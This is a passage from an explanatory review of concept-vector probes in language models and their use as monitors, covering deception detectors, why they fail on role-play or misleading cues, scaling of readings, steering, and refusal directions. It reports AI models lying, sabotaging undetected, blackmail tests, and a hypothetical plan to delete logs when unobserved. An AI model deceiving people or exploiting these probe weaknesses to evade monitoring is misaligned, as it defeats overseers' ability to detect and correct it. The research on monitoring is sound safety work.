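| Goldowsky-Dill's honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
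| The new probe's training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe can do much worse than guessing if it gives more weight to disobedience than to falsehood. Suppose its deception score adds 1 point if a statement is false and 3 points if it disobeys an instruction. In training, every lie also breaks an instruction to tell the truth, so lies score 4, honest answers score 0, and the AUROC is 1. In the brackets test, the wrong answer obeys the instruction and scores 1, while the correct answer disobeys it and scores 3. The probe ranks every wrong answer below every correct one, so the AUROC is 0.

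The new probe was trained on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some of the training prompts told the model to give the wrong answer, which separated whether an answer was true from whether it followed instructions. The probe scored at least 0.900 on both role-play tests in all three models.

The perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising because the researchers designed the training set to remove that cue. The role-play result is more impressive because the training set contained no role-play characters. But von Klinski and colleagues expect other misleading cues remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for specific cues, yet scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

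### What counts as deception?

All these scores depend on the examples being labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome. Whether an answer is deceptive in this sense depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which can't be determined from the text alone.

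Role-play is the most common difficulty. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but added stage directions about its rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. When researchers showed it MASK prompts and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark would label its denial dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test, where the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate backstory.

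A false answer can also be a learned reflex. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may do so without trying to influence what Alice believes. In other cases, the prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop saying so. They think the model may have believed it was Qwen, in which case its answer was mistaken but honest.

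Such labels can make a probe's score too low or too high. A perfect detector of strategic deception would get an AUROC of only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if 40% of the supposed lies in the test set were harmless role-play and it scored them like honest text. A probe that detects only role-play would get an AUROC of 1 if every lie in the test set came from a character and every honest answer came from the normal assistant.

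A model's written reasoning can supply clearer labels for deception, because the model sometimes states its plan to deceive. But when labels come from these statements, every example labelled deceptive contains text about deceiving someone, and a probe can succeed by recognising that text. Smith and colleagues point out that such a test can't show whether the probe would catch a model that deceives without writing down its plan.

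### Training on more varied lies

A more modest goal is to detect statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive. Smith and colleagues consider this promising because such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. The transcripts include deception games, pressure to lie and long conversations in which the assistant behaves disreputably.

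The resulting probes detected sabotage and deception that the models had not put into words. This is the best evidence so far that broad training can overcome the failures of narrower probes. Other models had written nearly all of the training transcripts, so the probes learned mostly from activations recorded while a model read lies it had not written. Their success suggests that a model represents a lie it reads and a lie it tells in partly similar ways. That similarity would help detection, but it could also make it harder to distinguish a model that is lying from one that is reading a lie.

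*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that variety helps. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on several kinds of true and false statements did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on only one kind. The study could also predict how well a probe would transfer to another dataset from the cosine between its direction and that of a probe trained on that dataset, adjusted for how much the activations vary in each direction. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that this adjusted cosine predicts transfer better than an ordinary one, which fits Tsatsos's finding that the angle between two directions is a poor predictor of whether a probe still works.

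Broader training data can't cover every setting a deployed model will encounter, so an operator still has to test the probe on cases that separate lying from the words and situations that usually accompany it. For a deception monitor, these would include accurate summaries of a fraud, honest answers from a character with a reason to lie, and plainly worded falsehoods in routine work.

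## Does the reading measure how much of the concept is present?

A reading can often put texts in roughly the right order, but it doesn't measure an amount. A text that scores 10 for urgency isn't twice as urgent as one that scores 5, and a step from 5 to 6 may not reflect the same change in urgency as a step from 9 to 10. In a long conversation, even the order can reverse.

### Order, intervals and zero

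The scale of a number determines what one can conclude from it. Places in a race show only the order of finish, since the winner may lead by a second or an hour. Degrees Celsius also have equal intervals, but 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is set at the freezing point of water. Kilograms have a true zero, so one parcel can weigh twice as much as another.

Concept readings have no true zero. In the urgency example, the calm texts averaged 5 and the urgent ones 14. The text about the cat scored 6 and the request for a form 11. How many times more urgent the request seems depends on where one puts the zero:

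| Zero point | Cat | Form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Average calm text | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Midpoint between the averages | −3.5 | 1.5 | – |

The two texts are 5 points apart in every row, so moving the zero changes the ratio between their readings but not the difference. Researchers choose the zero in different ways. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an average activation before projecting, so its zero is the average of the texts used. Scherbakov and colleagues use a plain cosine, which is zero when the activation is perpendicular to the vector, and neutral texts may score well away from zero.

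The example texts themselves can supply both a zero and a unit:

r = (h · v − μ₋ · v) / ‖v‖²

An average text without the concept then has a reading of 0, an average text with it has a reading of 1, and adding c·v to the activation raises r by exactly c. The request for a form has a reading of (11 − 5)/9, or about 0.67. But a reading of 1 only means that a text is as urgent as the average example. If a language model wrote the examples to dramatise the concept, ordinary text may rarely get near 1.

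### Dot product, cosine and z-score

To compare different concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues convert cosines to z-scores:

z = (c − m) / s

Here c is the cosine, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that concept's cosines over a reference set. The choice of measure can change which of two tokens scores higher. Suppose token A has the activation (2, 6, 3) and token B, from another conversation, has (2, 2, 1). The urgency vector is still (2, 1, 2).

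| Measure | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 16 | 8 | A |
| Cosine | 0.76 | 0.89 | B |
| z-score, all conversations (m = 0.70, s = 0.10) | 0.6 | 1.9 | B |
| z-score, own conversation (A: m = 0.60, s = 0.08; B: m = 0.85, s = 0.04) | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |

A has the higher dot product because its activation is longer. Z-scores always keep the order of the cosines if they use a single reference set, but can reverse it if they use separate sets. B comes from a conversation in which most tokens have high cosines, so its own cosine doesn't stand out.

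When the researchers followed coding agents, they compared each reading with a separate set for each episode, made up of all the tokens the model generated in that episode. This shows when a concept rises or falls within an episode. But it makes the average z-score 0 in every episode, so an episode with high fear readings throughout has the same average as one with low readings throughout.

Standardising also matters when comparing two concepts at one token. Suppose a token has a cosine of 0.10 with urgency and 0.20 with politeness. If the reference set has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03 for urgency, and a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for politeness, the token's z-scores are 2.7 and 0.4. The token is unusually urgent and about as polite as most, even though its cosine with politeness is twice its cosine with urgency. This doesn't mean that it contains more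 urgency than politeness, because the z-scores depend on the reference set. Compared with a set of emergency calls, the same token might have a negative z-score for urgency.

A z-score can't be interpreted without knowing its reference set. Scherbakov and colleagues, in a study of how Qwen3-8B reasons, standardised readings over single tokens for one comparison and over averages of whole reasoning traces for another. Averages usually vary less than single-token readings, so the same difference in cosine produces a larger z-score in the second comparison. The researchers warn against comparing z-scores between the two.

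### Do readings rise with intensity?

Product reviews provide some of the clearest evidence that readings are graded. Scherbakov and colleagues took 4,000 Amazon reviews of similar length, with 100 reviews for each of four star ratings (1, 2, 4 and 5) in each of ten product categories. They subtracted the average activation for one-star reviews from the average for five-star reviews to get a sentiment direction at each layer of Qwen3-8B. At all 37 layers they tested, the four groups were ordered by star rating along this direction.

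The method itself puts the one-star and five-star groups in the right order, so the result is informative only because the other two groups fell between them, with two stars below four. That would happen by chance one time in twelve. The 37 layers aren't 37 separate tests, because each layer builds on the one before. Qwen3-8B has only 36 layers, so the count must include the token embeddings, where the order can come only from word choice. The order also doesn't show that the groups are equally spaced. Because the direction came from reviews, the result is only indirect evidence about vectors computed from stories.

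Sun and colleagues compared readings from Llama 3.1 8B with human ratings of intensity. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled comments and used the model's own ratings of the emotion words to find a valence axis and an arousal axis. They then took readings on 44,728 English words that people had rated for both qualities. At the best layer, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the readings account for about half of the variance in the valence ratings and about 5% in the arousal ratings. The researchers point out that arousal depends on context, which single words lack, so the arousal readings might match human ratings better on whole sentences.

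Scherbakov and colleagues extended the Tylenol test by varying the dose of three drugs in a user's message and, as a control, the number of steps the user had walked. In three models, some readings rose with the doses but hardly changed with the steps. However, they had picked the two vectors per model, out of 1,036, that best fitted this pattern. A test of vectors chosen beforehand would be more convincing.

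### Unequal steps

If a concept follows a curve in activation space, the readings can put its levels in the right order but space them unevenly. Suppose the activations for four levels of a concept lie on a half-circle of radius 1, at 180, 120, 60 and 0 degrees. The steps along the curve are equal, but the readings along the diameter are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the middle step looks twice as large as each of the others.

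*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found modest curvature of this kind for emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Choi and Weber asked the models to name the emotion in Reddit comments, kept the activations for correct answers, and trained a classifier on them for each pair of emotions. They used each classifier's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions, since emotions that are easier to tell apart should be farther apart. On a map based on these distances, the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. A second map, based on distances measured through chains of neighbouring emotions, partly straightened the V.

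Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it compresses large distances, and this alone could make a straight line look curved. But the researchers got the same main findings with other measures of distance. They conclude that a straight line is a good approximation over short ranges. Equal steps in a reading are therefore more likely to match equal steps in emotion between mild and moderate joy than between misery and joy.

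### Steering strength

Researchers can also test this by steering. Adding the concept vector at a layer raises the reading there by a known amount. If the reading measured how much of the concept is present, each further increase should make the output express more of it.

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They then had 190 participants rate the intensity of each emotion in the texts from 0 to 7. The table gives the average rating for the intended emotion.

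| Emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | +4.11 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | +3.95 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | +2.19 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | +2.19 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | +1.26 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | −0.29 |

Joy reached 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell, while surprise changed little at any strength. The researchers stopped at 0.35 because stronger steering often made the text incoherent. The differences between emotions may partly reflect the lengths of the vectors, because the researchers multiplied each vector by the strength without first scaling it to a standard length. Longer vectors therefore changed the activations more.

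Some work suggests that only a limited range of steering strengths is useful. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of most traits peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends choosing a strength within a limited range and capping the loss of quality. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), emotional intensity, as scored by a language model, rose with strength in all three models.

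A reply that uses more of a concept's vocabulary doesn't necessarily express the concept better. For 20 concepts in Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues counted how often steered replies used the 20 words most characteristic of each concept's stories. The steering score combines expression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Strength | Share of characteristic words | Steering score |
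|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87% | – |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

Between the last two strengths, the share of characteristic words rose by 40%, but the score hardly changed. The text may still have expressed the concept more strongly, with losses in fluency and relevance cancelling the effect on the score.

Readings on ordinary text may still be reliable despite these results, because strong steering can push activations far outside their normal range. If a vector is perpendicular to an activation, adding it at half the activation's length raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.45. In one experiment with Claude, the average emotion readings lay between −0.05 and 0.05. Sofroniew and colleagues used a strength of 0.05 in their blackmail test, which changes the cosine by only about 0.05, so their test shows more realistically how the model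 behaves at such readings.

### Overlapping concepts

A reading for one concept also picks up other concepts whose vectors point in similar directions. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943. If both vectors have length 1, adding the warmth vector to an activation raises the warmth reading by 1 and the empathy reading by 0.943.

One way to separate them is to remove the shared part from the empathy vector e:

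e′ = e − 0.943w

The result, e′, is perpendicular to the warmth vector w, but its length is only √(1 − 0.943²), or about 0.33. That leaves 11% of the squared length, so a monitor based on e′ has much less signal.

Solving for the two amounts runs into the same problem. If an activation contains a units of warmth and b units of empathy, and nothing else affects the readings, they are

warmth reading = a + 0.943b

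empathy reading = 0.943a + b

A purely warm text (a = 1, b = 0) gives a warmth reading of 1 and an empathy reading of 0.943. If noise lowers the warmth reading to 0.95, solving the equations gives a ≈ 0.55 and b ≈ 0.43, so a 5% error in one reading makes the text look almost as empathetic as warm.

Warmth and empathy are an extreme case of overlap, since the median cosine between warmth and the other 1,035 vectors is only 0.163. But larger groups of concepts also overlap. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cluster of 29 vectors about cooperation and compromise with an average cosine of 0.76, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size.

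To estimate how many distinct directions the 1,036 vectors cover, the researchers divided their total squared length, or energy, among perpendicular directions called modes. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of energy in each mode, the effective number of modes is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Ten equal shares would give 10, and the Qwen3-8B vectors give 10.3. This measure depends heavily on the largest modes. The first has 23.8% of the energy and contributes 0.057 of the 0.097 in the denominator. The largest 46 modes account for 90% of the energy. Smaller modes may still contain distinctions that matter for safety, but the set has far fewer than 1,036 independent directions.

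As a result, many readings rise and fall together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest mode, which runs from good to bad, has a cosine of 0.90 with the vector for earning trust and −0.80 with the vector for exploitation. Moving an activation one unit towards the good end raises the trust reading by 0.90 and lowers the exploitation reading by 0.80, even if the text involves neither. If ten related monitors raise an alarm at once, their alarms are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

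Perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independent qualities either. Sun and colleagues made their valence and arousal axes exactly perpendicular, but at full strength, steering towards pleasantness raised the text's arousal by 0.49 on a five-point scale, almost as much as steering towards arousal did (0.50). Steering towards unpleasantness raised it by 0.22. The researchers note that people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing, so the side effect may come from how people use language rather than from a fault in the axes.

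### Comparing tokens and turns

How useful a reading is depends on the type of token. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found the clearest signal on punctuation, followed by function words and then content words. The order was reversed at the embeddings. Averaging over tokens makes readings more reliable. The first 64 tokens were enough to separate stories for a concept from stories for its opposite with an AUROC of 0.95 at layers 18 to 27, and 128 tokens were enough at every layer.

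Language has a smaller effect. In the middle layers, the difference between a concept's stories and its opposite's varies slightly between Mandarin and the other four languages. This variation is 9–12% of the vector's length, so it can change the gap between the readings for the two sets of stories by at most about that much.

The preceding message can affect the reading far more. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) computed vectors for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models and took readings over 100 ten-turn conversations per model. At the token that opens the assistant's reply, readings from consecutive turns had a median correlation of 0.50. When they replaced the user's next message with a request for the model to rate its own state, the reading shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and its correlation with the reading after the original message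 was only 0.12.

A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the reading just as much, so the emotional subject of the other question is unlikely to be the cause. Both questions called for a single number, and the reading at that token may partly reflect the kind of answer the model is about to give. An operator should therefore compare readings taken at the same position and after similar kinds of message.

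Readings averaged over whole replies avoid this problem, but they also drifted, changing significantly between the first and tenth turns in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. On average, wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, while impulsivity rose by 0.64. Either the models' states changed or the scale did, and the readings alone can't show which. The models' own ratings don't settle this, because they rose for all four concepts and had little connection with the readings taken before the models were asked to rate themselves.

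The same uncertainty applies to the readings from coding agents. Scherbakov and colleagues gave three models programming tasks with tests that no correct program could pass, and the fear readings rose over the course of the episodes in all three. The researchers suggest this reflects repeated failure, but the readings might also rise simply because the episode is long. Running solvable tasks for the same number of turns would help separate the two explanations.

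### Reversals in long conversations

An operator can correct for drift by moving the zero, but that doesn't help if the order reverses. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such reversals in Gemma 3 27B. They used logistic regression to find a factuality direction from yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question, they took a reading φ on the right answer and another on the wrong one, then added up the differences:

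margin = sum of [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

A positive margin means right answers generally get a higher factuality reading than wrong ones. When the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and included examples of wrong answers, the margin became negative. The direction might have represented the answer the model was expected to give instead of the true one, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that would work in both settings.

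They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the assistant talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed positive, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers also changed, and after the second conversation its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. A monitor using this direction would have rated the model's false claims as factual.

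The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they are conscious, the readings flipped back and forth with the speaker. They changed much less after stories that were clearly science fiction. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version, so tests on small models may underestimate the problem. The tests covered only a few conversations, several of them chosen to be dramatic, so the results don't show how often reversals happen in ordinary use.

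The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a related direction, read just before the answer. Steering with it normally made the model more likely to say yes, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more likely to say no. After the conversation about consciousness, steering still had its usual effect.

An operator can check for reversals by copying the conversation at intervals and adding questions with known answers to the copy, so that the questions don't shift the readings in the live conversation. The questions should be about the conversation's topic, because general science questions would not have revealed either reversal.

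## Which concepts does one direction fail to capture?

One direction can often show whether a concept is present. It is much worse at showing which of several values the concept takes, or how people and statements relate. The day of the week, the length of a line of text, and who is deceiving whom all take more than one number to represent.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which covers every concept, "almost certainly false". Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as numbers arranged in a spiral. But monitoring depends only on the weaker claim that one direction is enough to detect the concepts an operator cares about.

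### Days on a circle

The best-known exceptions are the days of the week and the months, which each formed a circle in calendar order in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) found these circles by grouping similar components of sparse autoencoders and examining the activations that each group reconstructs.

In an idealised version, the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, each about 51 degrees from the next. The table gives their readings along two directions.

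| Day | Direction pointing at Monday | Direction that best separates all seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.43 |

When the days of the week lie on a circle, the direction pointing at Monday gives the same reading for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Turning it a quarter of the way towards Tuesday gives every day a different reading, and no other angle separates the days better. But the readings for Monday and Tuesday then differ by only 0.19, compared with a distance of 0.87 on the circle, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. Adding a second direction at right angles to the first solves the problem, because the two readings together give the position on the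 circle.

Seven separate monitors, one for each day, would also work, because one direction can capture a single day such as Monday, though not the day of the week. A monitor for Monday only needs a threshold between 0.62 and 1.00 on the direction pointing at Monday. You can find that direction by taking the difference in means between texts about Monday and texts about the other days.

Engels and colleagues count the circle as a single two-dimensional feature because no rotation or shift splits it into simpler parts. If you know one coordinate of a point on the circle, the other can take at most two values. Latitude and longitude, by contrast, can be split if they are nearly independent. The circle is still linear in a broader sense, since it lies in a flat plane.

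To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

A model can represent months on a circle without calculating by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was almost always right when the answer fell within the same year, as with three months after June, but did poorly when the answer ran past December, as with three months after November. Both are a quarter turn, so they should be equally easy for a model that moves around the circle. The paper concludes that the model adds ordinary numbers, so for November it gets 11 + 3 = 14 and then has to convert 14 to February. The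 weakness may depend on the prompt, because Engels and colleagues, who counted only month names as possible answers, found that the slightly older Llama 3 8B solved 143 of 144 month problems.

It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples among the 1,000 groups of components they searched in GPT-2, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed others.

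### Seven points or a continuous ring?

A circle suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday also mean something, perhaps Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found seven separate states instead.

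Moving an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps barely changed the model's output near each day but changed it quickly in between. Adding a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the model predicted when a train leaves, moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most, but an equally large push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

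For sentences that are uncertain about the day, like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, so uncertainty doesn't fill the gaps between days either.

Concept vectors work better for separate states than they would for a continuous ring, because seven vectors, one per day, cover every state. Ordinary text makes this harder. In web page excerpts, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, mostly because the preceding text shifts all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23, still larger than the 0.19 gap between Monday and Tuesday in the table.

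Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete to begin with, so concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

### Quantities on curves

There is better evidence of continuous curves for such concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) varied one quantity at a time in otherwise similar texts and found activations often followed a curve. In tasks involving colour and temperature, moving an activation along the curve changed the model's output smoothly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found curves in how models represent numerical estimates. It concluded that purely linear representations are often inadequate, but it tested only numerical settings.

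*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model counts the characters in a line to decide where to break it. The model represents the count along a rippling curve that spans several dimensions.

A toy model shows what a ripple can add. Suppose a count of n has the activation

(3 cos 36n°, 3 sin 36n°, n/10)

This is a spiral that completes a turn every ten characters. The third number rises steadily, so a single direction separates a count of 20, which reads as 2, from a count of 40, which reads as 4. But counts of 20 and 21 are only 0.1 apart along that direction, compared with 1.86 in the full space. If noise typically moves a reading by 0.3, the monitor can tell short lines from long ones but can't detect one extra character, which the model can detect because it has all three numbers.

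### Several directions for one concept

*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a concept as a region of directions. The researchers trained 1,000 probes for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", using a different random sample of 2,000 descriptions for each probe. Two probes for the same concept usually had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers model this spread as a distribution and sample new vectors from it.

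The spread is only weak evidence that the concept is a region. Every probe may be slightly missing one true direction because of sampling error, as happened with vectors from small samples of stories. The cloud also didn't clearly improve steering. When Zhao and colleagues steered a model to make angry film reviews joyful, a single probe trained on all the data reached an average joyfulness of 3.02. Vectors from near the centre of the cloud reached 2.98, but the text was more coherent.

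Systematic differences between kinds of examples are better evidence, and Scherbakov and colleagues found one between languages. The part of the vector specific to Mandarin stories is 9–12% of the vector's length, enough to turn its direction by up to 7 degrees. Part of this offset is shared across concepts, and one direction explains 18–25% of its variation. Vectors built without stories in a given language still classified that language's stories almost perfectly, so the effect on detection is small.

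Refusal is the best-studied concept with several directions. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for more. They looked for directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added and stop refusing harmful ones when removed. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, for which mixtures of the form

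λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero

also control refusal. Geometrically, these mixtures form a cone.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one refusal direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers in between combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for directions that don't affect each other in this way and found several. These are steering results, so they don't show which directions would best detect refusal.

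In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) instead used the difference in means to compute vectors for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, such as declining harmful requests, asking for missing information and admitting a lack of ability. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Each vector came from only 32 prompts per side, so sampling error may have lowered the cosines. But sampling error alone wouldn't explain why the vectors for safety refusals grouped together, apart from those for refusals caused by a lack of information or ability.

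Steering with any of the 11 vectors had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The vectors differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for clarification.

One general vector might therefore detect all 11 kinds of refusal. If 11 vectors of length 1 all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine of √(6/11), or about 0.74, with each of them. Consistent with this, removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reduced refusals across categories. When Joad and colleagues removed only the safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were, for example, incomplete or beyond its abilities. A monitor built only from safety refusals might miss many of these other refusals.

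### Lies, roles and conditions

A lie depends on both what the model believes and what it states. Suppose one direction represents whether the model believes a claim, and another whether it asserts or denies the claim. Projecting the activation onto any single vector adds p if the model believes the claim and q if it asserts it:

| Believes the claim | Statement | Lie? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
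| No | Denies it | No | 0 |
| Yes | Asserts it | No | p + q |
| Yes | Denies it | Yes | p |
| No | Asserts it | Yes | q |

The readings for the two honest cases add up to p + q, as do the readings for the two lies. Lies and honest statements therefore have the same average reading for any p and q, so no threshold can put both lies above both honest statements. A single direction for lying can exist only if the model compares its belief with its statement and adds the result to the activation.

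Negation poses the same problem, because "not" reverses the meaning of whatever it applies to. Claude's anger readings reflected "not" only in later layers, so whether one direction is enough can depend on the layer.

A single direction for deception also doesn't capture who deceives whom. If an activation were just the sum of directions for Anna, Ben and deception, "Anna deceives Ben" and "Ben deceives Anna" would have identical readings. The model must also represent who has which role. Claude does some of this, since its vectors for the current speaker's emotion and for the other party's were nearly perpendicular. Honest texts alone won't separate deception by the assistant from related cases, so the contrast set should also include texts in which someone deceives the assistant or the assistant describes another person's lie.

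Conditional plans combine an action with a condition. "I'll delete the logs if you ask me to" is harmless, while "I'll delete the logs if nobody is watching" is not. A monitor that detects plans to delete logs would flag both. With twenty actions and twenty conditions, operators would need 400 vectors to cover every combination, which is too many if they also want to catch plans they haven't anticipated.

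### Concepts the model may lack

A model can't have a direction for something it never learned, such as a company's secret code name for a project. It may also lack one for a familiar relation. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations of relations whose two parts often appear together in text, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer combinations, such as a company and its chief executive.

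A failed search doesn't prove that the concept is absent, because a better definition might reveal it, as the labels "mine" and "yours" did for the Othello stones.

### Tests for an empty vector

The recipe does not reveal when a concept is missing, because subtracting one average from another almost always gives a nonzero vector, even if the two groups are random halves of the same collection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes and other interpretability methods can also produce plausible results in networks with random weights. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions.

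An empty vector can look excellent on the texts that produced it. Suppose someone randomly divides texts into two groups of N, and the activations vary equally in D directions. Each text pulls its group's average slightly towards itself, so it seems to fit the resulting vector. The AUROC on these texts is about

Φ(√(D/N))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above the mean. With 100 texts per group and 400 directions, this is Φ(2), or 0.98. On new texts, the same vector would score about 0.5.

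Several tests can expose such a vector:

| Test | Result if the vector is empty |
|---|---|
| Score new texts | AUROC close to 0.5 |
| Shuffle the labels many times and recompute the vector | The real labels do no better on new texts than the shuffled ones |
| Compute a second vector from separate texts | The cosine between the two is close to 0 |
| Steer with the vector and with random directions of the same length | The vector has no more effect than the random directions |

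The random directions are important because strong steering in any direction can disrupt a model. Scherbakov and colleagues compared them with concept vectors on jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer harmful requests. Steering Qwen3-8B against the concepts that an attack had shifted lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions lowered it to 0.377, about a third as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the concept vectors lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, while random directions had almost no effect (0.332).

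Another check is to repeat the procedure in an untrained copy of the network. If the vector detects the concept equally well there, the score probably reflects the words in the texts rather than anything the model has learned.

A vector can pass all these tests even if it detects an accompanying topic or style instead of the concept, so an operator still needs texts that contain one without the other.

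### When a coarse direction is enough

Defenders of concept vectors can reply that a monitor doesn't need to capture a concept's full structure. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the direction a model uses to represent a concept from the direction a probe uses to read it. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). Reading a happy text with the cat direction gives 0.6, a false signal. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", but it is 25% longer than the cat direction, which makes its readings more sensitive to noise.

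The defence works best when all forms of a concept share something that other texts lack. The weekday circle is an example. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday components vary most in intensity. Intensity sets the radius of the circle, so the whole structure is closer to a cone. One direction along the cone's axis might show that a text mentions a day of the week, but not which one. That could be enough for a first filter that passes suspicious texts to a person or another model.

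A single direction fails to capture a concept when forms of the concept lie on opposite sides of everything else. If cold weather has a reading of −1, mild weather 0 and hot weather 1, the average for extreme weather is 0, the same as for mild weather. The difference in means for "extreme temperature" is therefore zero along this direction, even though the model represents temperature perfectly. Separate vectors for hot and cold, with an alarm if either reading is high, would solve the problem.

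## How well do concept vectors work as monitors?

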